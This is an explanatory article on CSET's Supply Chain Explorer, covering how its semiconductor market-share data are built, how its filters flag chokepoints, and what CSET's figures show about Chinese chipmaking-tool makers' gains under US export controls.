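# CSET's Supply Chain Explorer: open semiconductor data for policy analysis

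## What the Supply Chain Explorer is and how its data are made

The Supply Chain Explorer is a free website that shows who supplies the tools, materials and processes used to make advanced logic chips. These are leading-edge chips that perform computation, such as the processors that train and run AI models. Users can also download the underlying dataset. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, publishes the Explorer through its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

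The site shows chip production as a chain of stages, such as fabrication. Each stage contains several processes, and each process has a list of inputs, which are the tools and materials it needs. Clicking an input opens a panel with a plain-English description, the notable suppliers and their countries, and market shares where ETO has them.

Filters change the colours of items in the supply chain. In an example from the documentation for the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, selecting Germany shades manual wire bonding tools strongly, because German firms have a large share of that market, and assembly inspection tools only faintly. Selecting a company highlights everything it supplies, even in small amounts. The site applies one filter at a time and updates the URL to match the view, so users can save or share a link to it.

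### Who built it, and for whom

CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in October 2022. In the launch post, ETO staff wrote that journals, patent offices, job boards and financial markets produce plenty of data on science and technology, but that collecting, linking and checking the data takes skills that even rich organisations may lack. ETO would do that work and give away the results. It presented three tools at the launch, of which only the Supply Chain Explorer was new. The Map of Science, a guide to the world's research literature, already existed and received an update. The Country Activity Tracker, a dashboard of national AI research, patents and investment, had come out that August. The Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped to fund the three tools and the wider platform, which now hosts eight public tools by CSET's count.

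Zachary Arnold and John VerWey conceived the Explorer. Their policy backgrounds, described in CSET's *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*, suggest that it was intended for a policy audience. Arnold, then ETO's analytic lead, is a lawyer who had published on AI safety, technology investment and skilled immigration. VerWey had worked on trade for three US government bodies, including the Commerce Department, and was advising on export controls at a national laboratory while consulting for CSET.

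Arnold, VerWey and colleagues (2022) wrote in *ETO Supply Chain Explorer* that the tool is meant to quickly orient non-experts to the inputs, players and relationships in chip production. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) announced it in a blog post, *A guide for the perplexed*, which named policymakers, business leaders, researchers and investors as the people who had to make decisions about chips without specialist knowledge. The post proposed using the tool to identify chokepoints, among other uses. A chokepoint is an input that few countries or firms supply and that is hard to replace, so withholding it would stop or slow production. To help users find chokepoints, the site has a market concentration filter that shades inputs by how few countries hold 75% of the market.

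Chokepoints interest governments that fear losing supplies and those that want to deny supplies to others. Governments usually deny supplies through export controls, which forbid or require a licence for the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers. These controls can cover chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, released a rule on "Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items" on December 2, 2024, and was amending it by January 16, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Compute governance, a newer field, aims to govern AI through the chips and data centres it needs. People in the field need to know how many firms and countries are involved in turning a design into a working AI processor, and whether any of them could be bypassed.

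### How a chip comes into being

Production begins with design, when engineers work out the circuits in specialised software called electronic design automation. They often license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core intellectual property, instead of designing everything themselves.

Fabrication turns the design into a physical object in a factory called a fab. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of semiconducting material, usually silicon. Lin describes the main processes in order in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guest post on ETO's blog. Deposition adds a thin film of material to the wafer. Photolithography, or lithography, draws the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching then carves the pattern into the film, and cleaning removes the debris. Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) polishes the surface flat for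 the next layer. Fabs also use ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. A fab repeats these steps for many layers, until the wafer carries a grid of finished chips.

Assembly, test and packaging come last. Workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, or dies, mount each one on a frame, wire it for external connections, enclose it in a protective case and test whether it works. Firms long regarded this stage as low-value. That has changed because logic chips now have so many transistors that packaging has become key to their performance, according to Our World in Data's *Assembly, testing and packaging* (2023), a page of chart data drawn from the Explorer.

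Machines do most of this work. The industry calls the machines that make, test and package chips "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" (SME), and "chipmaking tools" means the same thing.

### One input, from stage to supplier

The dataset is organized the same way as the website. For example, deposition tools are an input to the deposition process, which is part of the fabrication stage. Deposition materials are a separate input to that process because ETO distinguishes what a fab consumes from the equipment it keeps.

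The dataset divides the broad category "deposition tools" into variants, one of which, chemical vapour deposition tools, has variants of its own. Each variant has its own description, suppliers and, where figures exist, market shares. Lin took the shares in the table from the Explorer's first release, so they illustrate how finely the data divide a market but are too old to show who leads it today.

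| Type of deposition tool | What it does | Leading country and share | Suppliers Lin names there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature chemical vapour deposition | Heats gases until they react and leave a solid film on the wafer | US, 75% | Applied Materials |
| Plasma chemical vapour deposition | Drives the reaction with an electrically charged gas, at lower temperatures | US, 91% | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
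| Physical vapour deposition | Knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on the wafer | US, 92% | Applied Materials, KLA |
| Electrochemical coating | Plates the wafer with metal from a liquid bath | US, 100% | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Rapid thermal processing | Heats the wafer briefly to alter its films | US, 90% | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco |
| Tube-based diffusion and deposition | Treats batches of wafers in a furnace tube | Japan, 84% | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron |

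A user who looked only at the parent input would miss most of this. American firms were far ahead in five of the six types, but tube furnaces came mainly from Japan.

The site also has records for individual suppliers. Lam Research's record, for example, gives the location of its headquarters, its web address and the inputs it provides. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* reports that the first release covered 274 companies across North America, Europe, and East and Southeast Asia.

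The table provision.csv, which anyone can download, links suppliers to inputs. Each row pairs a supplier, which can be a firm or a country, with something it supplies, and includes a market share if ETO has one. Our World in Data needed only this file to chart the shares of assembly, test and packaging held by China, Taiwan, Malaysia and other countries.

Many rows have no number, since ETO may know that a country supplies an input without knowing how much of it. When there are numbers, the supplier countries filter adds up the shares of the selected countries and applies one of six shades, from 0% through bands of 20 points to 81–100%. Otherwise, it applies a medium shade if one selected country is a supplier and a darker shade if several are. A medium shade can therefore mean either a known share of the market or only that a selected country supplies the input, and the user has to open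 the panel to find out which.

ETO calculates a country's share of the market for an input by adding up the shares of all the companies it assigns to that country. It assigns companies by the headquarters of their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, regardless of where the factories are.

### Where the figures come from

ETO did little new market research for the Explorer's first release, in October 2022. Most of the data came from a January 2021 CSET report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain: Assessing National Competitiveness*, by Saif M. Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, and ETO put them into a more usable form. CSET researchers had compiled the material by hand from corporate websites and disclosures, specialised market research and industry groups' publications. In 2022 ETO's staff filled out the company profiles, including contact details, from producers'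 websites and the open internet.

ETO's change log gives 2019 as the year of most of the data it later replaced, so those market shares were about three years old when the site opened. Most of them stayed there until the summer of 2025. For most inputs, a comparison of the first release with a later one therefore starts from 2019. Lin described the figures as industry data from around 2021, and Our World in Data files its numbers for assembly, test and packaging under 2021, but that is the year the report came out.

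ETO published the replacement dataset on July 14, 2025. CSET analysts derived most of it from the May 2025 edition of a semiconductor equipment database maintained by TechInsights, a commercial research firm. They added data from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles chip sales figures, and from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. For most inputs, 2024 shares replaced 2019 shares.

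The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* describes the other big addition, market shares for individual companies. Until then the site had shown shares only by country. A user in 2023 could learn that American firms held 91% of the market for plasma chemical vapour deposition tools, and that those firms were Applied Materials and Lam Research, but not how the two split that share. Company shares help users judge whether a market has one indispensable seller or two competing ones.

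ETO also revised its categories of inputs and updated the countries to which it assigns companies. Both changes make releases harder to compare, because a share can change when a category includes different machines or a company is assigned to a different country, even if actual sales stay the same. The switch of source also makes comparison harder, since a 2019 figure from the CSET report and a 2024 figure from the TechInsights database may be based on different market definitions.

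The update did not cover every input. As of July 2025, some still had shares from 2019 or 2022, so the shares shown side by side for two inputs could be five years apart.

A further release in 2026 added 2025 data to the Explorer, according to a post listed on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO Blog*. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who had both helped review and test the tool, used the new market shares in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, published on September 15, 2026. Their analysis puts Chinese firms' share of the world market for deposition tools at 9.8% in 2025, up 2.4 percentage points in a year. This update of the market shares came little more than a year at most after the first, which had taken almost three years.

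### What ETO advises against

ETO describes the Explorer as high-level. In the July 2025 documentation it cautions that supply chain managers, compliance analysts and other specialists who need very granular data may find the tool less relevant to their work. It also names six uses for which the tool is unsuitable:

- Tracking trends over time. The site offers a snapshot of the supply chain and contains no historical data.
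- Managing a supply chain, for example by sourcing products, planning logistics or vetting vendors. The data are generally neither specific nor current enough.
- Measuring the size or profitability of the chip industry. ETO writes that the dataset has no financial or economic data beyond countries' market shares for specific inputs. (This wording sits oddly beside the July 2025 release, which has company shares and market sizes too.)
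- Researching individual firms in detail. The dataset has nothing on a firm's manufacturing capacity or on where its plants are.
- Working out where chip production physically happens, because the headquarters of the ultimate parent decides a company's country.
- Anything that requires highly up-to-date figures.

ETO adds that it believes the data give a good overall picture of the global supply chain, old figures included.

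## Finding chokepoints with the Explorer

The quickest way to look for chokepoints in the Explorer is the market concentration filter, which shades production stages and inputs. The documentation from the Emerging Technology Observatory gives the exact rule:

- The darkest shade applies if suppliers in a single country control more than 75% of the market.
- Otherwise, a medium shade applies if suppliers in three or fewer countries control 75% of it.
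- Otherwise, there is no shade.

The rule counts countries, not firms, so an input sold by two Japanese rivals gets the same shade as one sold by a Japanese monopolist. The shade is useful to a government considering export controls because it roughly indicates how many governments would have to act together to cut off most of the supply, but it is less useful to a fab manager looking for a second supplier. The documentation doesn't explain how the filter treats inputs for which ETO has no market-share data, so a missing shade doesn't prove that many countries supply an input.

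The table applies the rule to the 2024 shares that CSET published in its July 2025 analysis of the updated data. Some shades may have changed since then.

| Input | Largest known shares, 2024 | Shade under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Darkest |
| Deposition tools, all types | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | Medium (US and Japan: 76%) |
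| Physical vapour deposition tools | US 86%, China 10% | Darkest |
| Chemical vapour deposition tools | US 78%, China 7% | Darkest |
| Dry etch tools | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | Medium (US and Japan: 88%) |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | Medium (US and Japan: 80%) |
| Linear and discrete test tools | China 69%, US 16% | Medium (China and US: 85%) |

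Some of these inputs are close to the threshold between two shades. If American firms lost three percentage points of market share in chemical vapour deposition tools, the shade would drop to medium, although a fab buying one would have hardly more choice than before. China would need only about seven more points for linear and discrete test tools to turn dark. The shares in the panel are therefore worth reading before drawing any conclusion from a shade.

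### How finely to divide an input

Deposition tools get a medium shade as a group, but the physical and chemical vapour deposition tools within that group both get the darkest shade. The group total combines machines that do different jobs, and American firms are weaker in some of the other types. American firms alone account for 86% of the supply of physical vapour deposition tools, but a policymaker who looked only at the group total would conclude that the United States needed Japan's help to cut off most of the supply.

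Splitting an input into narrower categories can also lighten its shade. Lin gives figures from the Explorer's older release for scanners, the lithography machines that project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which chipmakers need to mass-produce the most advanced chips. It also had 91% of the market for argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanners, the next most capable type. But Japan's Nikon held 43% of the market for the simpler "dry" ArF scanners, which would give that input a medium shade. The Netherlands could not have cut off dry scanners by itself, even though lithography as a whole gets the darkest shade.

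The leading country can also differ between types of the same tool. In the same release, American firms had 84% of the market for conductor etching tools, while Japan's Tokyo Electron had 60% of the market for dielectric etching tools, which carve insulating layers. The table's combined figure for dry etch tools shows only an American lead.

The most useful level of detail is the one at which a buyer can't replace a product in one category with a product in another. A fab that needs a physical vapour deposition tool can't use a furnace instead, so the subtypes are a better guide here than the group. If the categories are too fine, however, every model of machine has a single maker and everything looks like a chokepoint. The number of dark inputs on the site is therefore a poor measure of how fragile chip production is.

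### Lin's lesser-known candidates

Lin used the filter to look for chokepoints that get less attention than ASML's scanners or TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most leading-edge chips. All her figures come from the older release, in which most shares date from 2019. Three of her candidates stand out.

Wafer bonding and aligning tools join wafers. Austria's EV Group had 83% of this market and Germany's SUSS MicroTec had 13%. These tools received little attention in early US export controls, and Lin suggests that policymakers take another look at them.

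Resist processing tools, or "tracks", coat wafers with the light-sensitive layer that lithography needs. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, had 96% of the market for tracks that work with advanced scanners. Firms in Germany, China and South Korea made only less advanced tracks. A fab with a Dutch scanner would still have needed a Japanese track.

Rapid thermal processing tools came mostly from American suppliers. The Explorer describes them as a particularly significant chokepoint because several fabrication steps depend on them. They were also an early target of US export controls.

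The case for treating tracks and rapid thermal processing tools as chokepoints is stronger than the case for wafer bonders. There is evidence that rival track producers could not match the leaders, and that fabs need rapid thermal processing tools repeatedly. For wafer bonders, Lin offers little evidence beyond the concentration itself.

She also tried the supplier countries filter on a possible coalition of the US, Japan, the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. Most of the supply chain turned dark blue. The two exceptions were integrated assembly tools, where Singapore had 98% of the market, and wafer bonders, where the coalition had only 18% because Austria was not on the list. An analyst who uses the filter this way needs to try several lists of countries, since leaving out one country can create a gap.

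### Why concentration is not enough

Japan had an 88% share of the market for wafer handlers in the older release, well above the threshold for the darkest shade. Yet the Explorer describes the technology as "relatively less complex", and Lin found that the US, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also made wafer handlers. If Japan stopped selling them, producers elsewhere could probably expand. Crystal-growing furnaces are similar. Few countries supply them, but the Explorer rates them as low in value and complexity.

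A dark shade is therefore a reason to investigate an input. The Emerging Technology Observatory likewise writes in its summary that wafer bonders, ArF scanners and ion implanters are worth a second look "by this metric, at least".

That second look should start with substitutes, because even an inferior one can weaken a chokepoint. ASML had the whole market for EUV scanners, but according to press reports that Lin cites, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older deep ultraviolet machines to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones.

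Complexity matters because it affects how hard a product is to copy, but it is not the same as price or market size. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, estimates that a specialty gas and chemical industry worth roughly $5 billion underpins a chip industry worth $1 trillion. Losing a cheap gas can stop a fab just as losing an expensive machine can. The report's remedies include strategic mineral reserves and second suppliers that chipmakers have approved in advance. These suggest also checking how much stock buyers hold and whether they could switch suppliers without a long delay.

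It also takes time to build a rival. CSET traces Hwatsing, China's main maker of chemical mechanical planarization tools, to research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. The company dates from 2013. China's share of the market for these tools was 1.5% in 2022, then jumped to almost 11% in 2023. Reaching that share took more than twenty years, even though these are among the less complex fabrication tools. Market share can stay low for years while a competitor develops, so one year's sales data may give little warning.

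In the older release, American firms had 96% of the market for electronic design automation software. Lin still doubts that the US can keep control of chip design, partly because China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries had meaningful shares of it. This is weak evidence, since designers in those countries may have been using American software. Her better argument is that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than a machine, so a ban on them would be harder to enforce.

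The Explorer's panels help an analyst assess complexity and alternative suppliers. The analyst needs other sources for stocks, spare capacity and the time needed to approve a new supplier.

### Mattson and the headquarters rule

The shares also depend on the rule that assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent. Mattson Technology is a good test of this rule.

Mattson makes rapid thermal processing tools and dry stripping tools, which remove leftover light-sensitive coating from the wafer. The entry *Mattson Technology, Inc* in the member directory of SEMI, an industry association, lists an address in Fremont, California. But Beijing E-Town, a state-backed Chinese firm, bought the company in 2016. Under the ultimate parent rule, Mattson should have counted as Chinese since the Explorer launched in 2022.

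The older release of the Explorer apparently classified Mattson as American. Lin's post, based on that release, lists Mattson among the American firms that together had 90% of the rapid thermal processing market. CSET's July 2025 analysis counts it as Chinese. The Explorer's change log for that month includes updated country affiliations, which would fit a correction, but it doesn't name any companies.

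Mattson may not have been the only case. Lin credits the UK with 43% of the market for core intellectual property because of Arm, which she describes as "UK-based, Japanese-owned". The ultimate parent rule would give that share to Japan. The older release seems to have sometimes assigned market share by a subsidiary's own headquarters, contrary to the rule in today's documentation.

One company's nationality can change how a whole market looks in the Explorer. If Mattson had 15 points or more of the American 90% in rapid thermal processing, recoding it would bring the US down to 75% or less, and the Explorer would no longer give the input its darkest shade. The effect is larger in dry stripping, a small market worth about $300 million in 2024. CSET gives China and Japan 35% each there, with Mattson as the leading supplier. The Chinese toolmaker NAURA accounts for 7 of China's 35 points, so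 Mattson could have as many as 28. If CSET had coded Mattson as American, China's share might have been as low as 7%.

CSET reports that China's share of dry stripping has risen 17 points since 2019. Reclassifying Mattson as Chinese probably doesn't explain the rise. CSET's figures suggest that China already had about 18% in 2019, and CSET describes the other Chinese suppliers, NAURA and AMEC, as newcomers. Most of that 18% was therefore presumably Mattson's, which means CSET counted Mattson as Chinese in both years.

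Neither label fully describes the company. The state-owned newspaper China Daily (2020) reported that Mattson opened a production base in Beijing in October 2018 and that mainstream Chinese chipmakers were using its products. The US government can restrict what Mattson ships from California, whoever owns the company, but it has much less control over what the Chinese parent builds in Beijing. An analyst studying American leverage over Mattson would need to know about both locations, which a single country label can't show.

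### When location matters more

Across the industry, there is a large gap between where suppliers have their headquarters and where they make their products. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) describes a Semiconductor Industry Association report published on October 9, 2026. US chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and buy 95% of it from companies headquartered in the US, Europe and Japan. Only 68% of the inputs are made or assembled in those regions. If both percentages refer to total spending, chipmakers spend about $7 billion a year on goods that are sold by companies headquartered in those regions but made elsewhere.

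This figure can't be used to correct the Explorer's shares, because it covers what American chipmakers buy, while the Explorer covers world markets. It also doesn't mean that $7 billion of supplies come from hostile countries. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts the share of US chipmakers' equipment and materials that originates in China at more than 5%. Much of the rest may come from friendly countries where Western toolmakers have factories. For example, Axcelis, an American maker of ion implanters, plans a factory in Pyeongtaek, South Korea (Hsiao, 2026, *Axcelis to build new Korea manufacturing site in US$35 million expansion*). *Applied Materials invests US$500 million in Singapore to meet AI chip demand* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a much larger investment. The Explorer would still count both companies as entirely American.

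That treatment is right for some questions. A government that wants to stop a firm from selling to a certain country needs legal power over the firm, and it usually has the most power over companies based in its own territory. The Dutch and Japanese governments, for example, could control exports of advanced scanners because ASML and Nikon answered to them. Headquarters data are therefore a reasonable guide to who could impose such controls, though a host country can also block exports from a foreign-owned factory.

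Wars, earthquakes and power cuts affect the factories in a place regardless of who owns them. For example, Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, as a by-product of liquefied natural gas, and attacks on its gas plants during the US-Israeli war with Iran disrupted that supply in 2026. The loss alarmed the industry, but Qatar's share is far below the 75% that would give it the filter's darkest shade, so an analyst relying on concentration alone could have overlooked the danger. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), a briefing from April, forecast no immediate threat to chip production, so an analyst relying on location data alone could have overestimated it.

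Some dependencies are inside the tools. *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC has asked its suppliers for alternative motors because export controls threaten its fabs. A tool that an American company assembles in America can still depend on a Chinese magnet, and an analyst would need a list of the tool's parts to find that out.

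Location data do exist for chip factories. *The chip landscape*, an OECD paper, uses SEMI's World Fab Watch, a commercial quarterly dataset on the location, volume, technical capabilities and planned expansion of wafer fabs worldwide. It covers the factories that make chips, so someone who wants to know where the deposition tools or tracks come from would still have to trace the toolmakers' plants, probably company by company.

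## Measuring China's gains in chipmaking tools for export-control policy

A government that restricts a chokepoint also needs to know whether the target country is building its own substitute. CSET has used the Explorer's data to measure this for China since July 2025, when the most important US controls were almost three years old.

### CSET and the 2022 controls

The Biden administration announced those controls on October 7, 2022. They blocked sales of the most powerful American AI chips to China and restricted chipmaking tools. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls them a landmark in US-China relations. The Explorer opened to the public only days later, so it can't have informed them.

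If CSET influenced the 2022 controls, it did so through earlier reports and former staff. The clearest link is Saif Khan, lead author of the January 2021 report that supplied most of the Explorer's first data. Khan left CSET in 2021 for the National Security Council. According to CSET's biography of him, he worked there on semiconductor and AI policy and also advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department writes the export rules. His career put someone who knew CSET's research close to the decision, but it isn't evidence of what he recommended or whether the rule would have looked different without him.

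When the United States tightened the controls in 2023 and again in December 2024, the Explorer still held mostly market shares from 2019, so officials could not have used it to see how fast Chinese toolmakers were growing. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added Hwatsing, the Chinese maker of planarization tools, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licensing requirements. CSET published its measure of Hwatsing's rise seven months later.

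### What CSET measured in 2025 and 2026

CSET's July 2025 analysis, by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, compares countries' shares of world tool sales in 2019 and 2024. Toolmakers report their revenue to TechInsights, which supplements these reports with public information and its own modelling. Dohmen and Feldgoise calculated the shares from those figures, using the headquarters rule that counts Mattson as Chinese. Their September 2026 update added figures for 2025.

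| Tool type | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share, 2025 | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization | +8 points | 12.6% | Hwatsing |
| Etch and clean | +6 points | 10.2% | NAURA, AMEC, Mattson |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | Almost none | 0.2% | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) |

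China's share of the deposition tool market rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, a gain of six points before rounding. In physical vapour deposition, the Chinese firm NAURA went from 1% to 10%. But Chinese firms still had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is critical for the most advanced chips. Across all deposition tools, American firms lost very little share, while Japan lost about as much as China gained.

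The American share of planarization, by contrast, fell seven points to 60%. China's clear failure was in lithography, where SMEE had only 4% of the market even for i-line machines, an old type that fabs use for less advanced chips.

China's largest share was in linear and discrete test tools, where it rose 24 percentage points to 69%. Dohmen and Feldgoise attribute the progress in test tools partly to technical barriers that are lower than in fabrication.

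Comparing market shares can mislead when the markets differ in size. In 2024, China had 35% of the $300 million market for dry stripping tools, or roughly $100 million in sales, and 11% of the $18.5 billion market for dry etch tools, or roughly $2 billion (market sizes are approximate). NAURA's and AMEC's gains in dry etching therefore matter far more commercially than China's tie with Japan in dry stripping.

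The update shows the same pattern in fabrication, except in ion implanters. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that China made its largest gain of 2025 in ion implanters, where its share rose 2.8 points after falling over the previous five years. That year China lost some share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools, after gaining five points in test tools and four in advanced packaging tools between 2019 and 2024. A single year's reversal is weak evidence of decline, because a country's share can fall while its sales rise if the rest of the market grows faster.

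### What market share leaves out

Dohmen and Feldgoise call market share a high-level, lagging indicator of innovation and warn against using it to judge what a particular company can make. For example, 박 (2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*, a South Korean news article that cites Reuters, reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai was producing immersion lithography machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, for SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers. Reports of the project go back to 2023, but machines add to market share only once they are sold.

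The machines' precision and yield are still unproven, and Bank of America estimated that even the full 2027 output would cost ASML only 2.4% of its revenue. The 0.2% share therefore reasonably describes China's commercial position in 2025, but it poorly predicts what Chinese engineers will be able to build in 2028.

The dataset also omits tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use, an obvious concern with Huawei. Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) that Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries don't report the data he used to study the Chinese industry, and that tools they build for Huawei's own network of fabs would not appear in it. If such tools become common, China's true capacity will grow faster than its market share.

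The data don't record where each sale took place. A user can see that NAURA gained share but not whether it sold to a fab in Shanghai or in Malaysia. The data also don't show which Chinese chipmakers bought American tools, which export-control officials often want to know.

Rising sales also don't necessarily mean a healthy business. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the first-half accounts of ten listed Chinese toolmakers. Revenue rose at nine of them, by 13.9% to 49.1%, but gross margins mostly didn't.

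### World share and domestic share

CSET's figures are small compared with another that circulated in 2026. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that about 35% of the tools installed in Chinese fabs in 2025 were made in China, up from roughly 25% in 2024. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, attributes the 35% figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

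Most of the gap comes from different denominators. CSET divides Chinese toolmakers' sales by worldwide purchases, while the 35% covers only fabs in China. In Allen's figures for 2023, Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of world sales by value and 9.6% of sales to customers in China. If they sold almost everything at home, China must have bought about a third of the world's tools. A Chinese firm could then have supplied every fab in China with some type of tool and still have had only about a third of the world market.

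The two figures also measure different things. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that Chinese tools made up about 23% of what Chinese firms spent on new equipment in 2025, but about one in three of the machines in their fabs. *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, gives almost the same percentage for 2025, 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021.

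A count of machines gives a cheap cleaning tool the same weight as a lithography scanner that costs tens of millions of dollars. For example, China bought 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 but provided only 36% of its revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML can't sell its most expensive machines in China.

ETNews describes the 35% figure as a share of all the machines already in Chinese fabs, but the Chinese share of such a large stock shouldn't rise by ten points in a year. If half of the machines added in 2025 wereChinese, the fabs would have had to increase their total number of machines by two-thirds that year to lift the Chinese share from 25% to 35%. The figure is more plausible as the share of machines installed during 2025.

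The 23% figure is better for comparison with CSET's data because it measures money spent in a single year. If China still bought about a third of the world's tools in 2025, the 23% figure implies a world share of around 8%. That is compatible with CSET's figures of 10–13% in China's best fabrication categories and almost nothing in lithography.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market also varies by tool. Yole Group puts it at over 30% for deposition, etch and clean, and planarization, and about 12% for ion implantation. Even in their strongest categories, they may have supplied only about a third of the market.

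### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Chinese toolmakers are gaining share on every one of these measures. The dispute is over how much of the gain export controls caused.

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) that the controls accelerated China's shift to local suppliers. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to use locally made chips, but they were reluctant because foreign chips generally performed better. Chinese toolmakers also struggled to find customers, and despite state support since 2014, they had only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. The controls gave fabs their own reason to accept inferior local tools, because they might soon lose their foreign suppliers. Toolmakers need feedback from those fabs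 to improve.

Dohmen and Feldgoise also think this environment "almost certainly" raised demand for Chinese suppliers. The timing of some gains in their data fits this view. Hwatsing's jump in planarization came in 2023, the year after the main controls, and Piotech won nearly all its share of chemical vapour deposition in 2023 and 2024. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, from November 2026, people in the Chinese industry also credit US-led restrictions with speeding up its growth, to the point that dozens of firms now make similar tools.

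Shivakumar and his colleagues weaken their case by comparing that 10–15% with the 35% for 2025, which appears to count machines. But Yole measures domestic share the same way throughout, and its figure still almost triples in four years, so the acceleration is probably not just an artefact of measurement.

Allen argues that China would have tried to replace foreign chipmaking tools with domestic ones even without US export controls. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015 called for domestic firms to supply half of certain chipmaking tools by 2020, and for a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Three years later, the US restricted chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE, a step Allen treats as the start of the modern controls. NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the main controls. Research spending at eight listed toolmakers grew very fast before the controls and somewhat more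 slowly after 2021.

Allen adds that trade can also build up a competitor. Until October 2022, American experts could legally advise Chinese toolmakers, and American firms could sell them critical parts. China made faster progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the US imposed no such controls and foreign firms sometimes helped to train local suppliers. Allen accepts that controls made China more eager to replace American tools, but he argues that eagerness doesn't give a company the ability to build them. The memory chipmaker YMTC started a campaign to replace American tools in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, and the work occupied more than 800 people full-time.

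The House committee starts from similar premises but goes further. It argues that narrow controls give Chinese toolmakers a few products to replace at a time and busy fabs in which to test the replacements, while broad controls would force China to replace everything at once, with fewer fabs as customers. In making this argument, the committee concedes that badly designed controls can help Chinese toolmakers.

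Market shares can't settle the matter, because both sides expect them to rise. They disagree about the share Chinese firms would have had in 2025 without the controls, which nobody can observe. Comparing tool types doesn't solve the problem, because Washington aimed its strictest controls at the most difficult technologies, such as EUV lithography, where Chinese firms would have struggled anyway. Allen's comparison with solar cells has the same flaw, and he cautions against reading too much into it.

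Other factors also contributed. A source quoted in a Reuters story in Daily Sabah says a Chinese government requirement for fabs to use at least 50% domestic equipment accelerated NAURA's work on etching. The export controls are partly responsible for that effect only if they led Beijing to adopt the rule.

Stockpiling also distorts the trend. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House committee. Allen thinks they were buying early, before further controls arrived. Such purchases temporarily lower Chinese toolmakers' share. When the orders stop, the share rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before.

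A better test would use annual shares starting well before 2018, broken down by tool and by the buyer's location. An analyst could then check whether substitution sped up in each tool type after controls on that type began. CSET's two analyses mostly compare 2019, 2024 and 2025. Even the better test would work poorly for cases like YMTC, which acted before the controls applied to it.

The answer also matters less to policy than the argument suggests, because the controls were meant to limit China's advanced chips, not the growth of its toolmakers. The House committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though an outside estimate was 800,000. It expected American companies to produce more than 14 million. A policymaker could reasonably accept some extra competition in deposition tools in exchange for that gap.

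### Who has used the figures

Bloomberg cited the July 2025 analysis in an article about China's difficulties with lithography. According to CSET's note on the coverage, the article quoted Dohmen and Feldgoise's judgement that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint".

On July 16, 2025, within days of publication, CSET also held an event that brought the findings to people with a say in policy or a financial stake in it. The two authors appeared with Dan Kim of TechInsights, former chief economist of the Commerce Department's chip-factory subsidy programme; Mario Palacios of Applied Materials, the company Hwatsing hoped to displace in planarization; and Saif Khan, who by then was advising the House committee.

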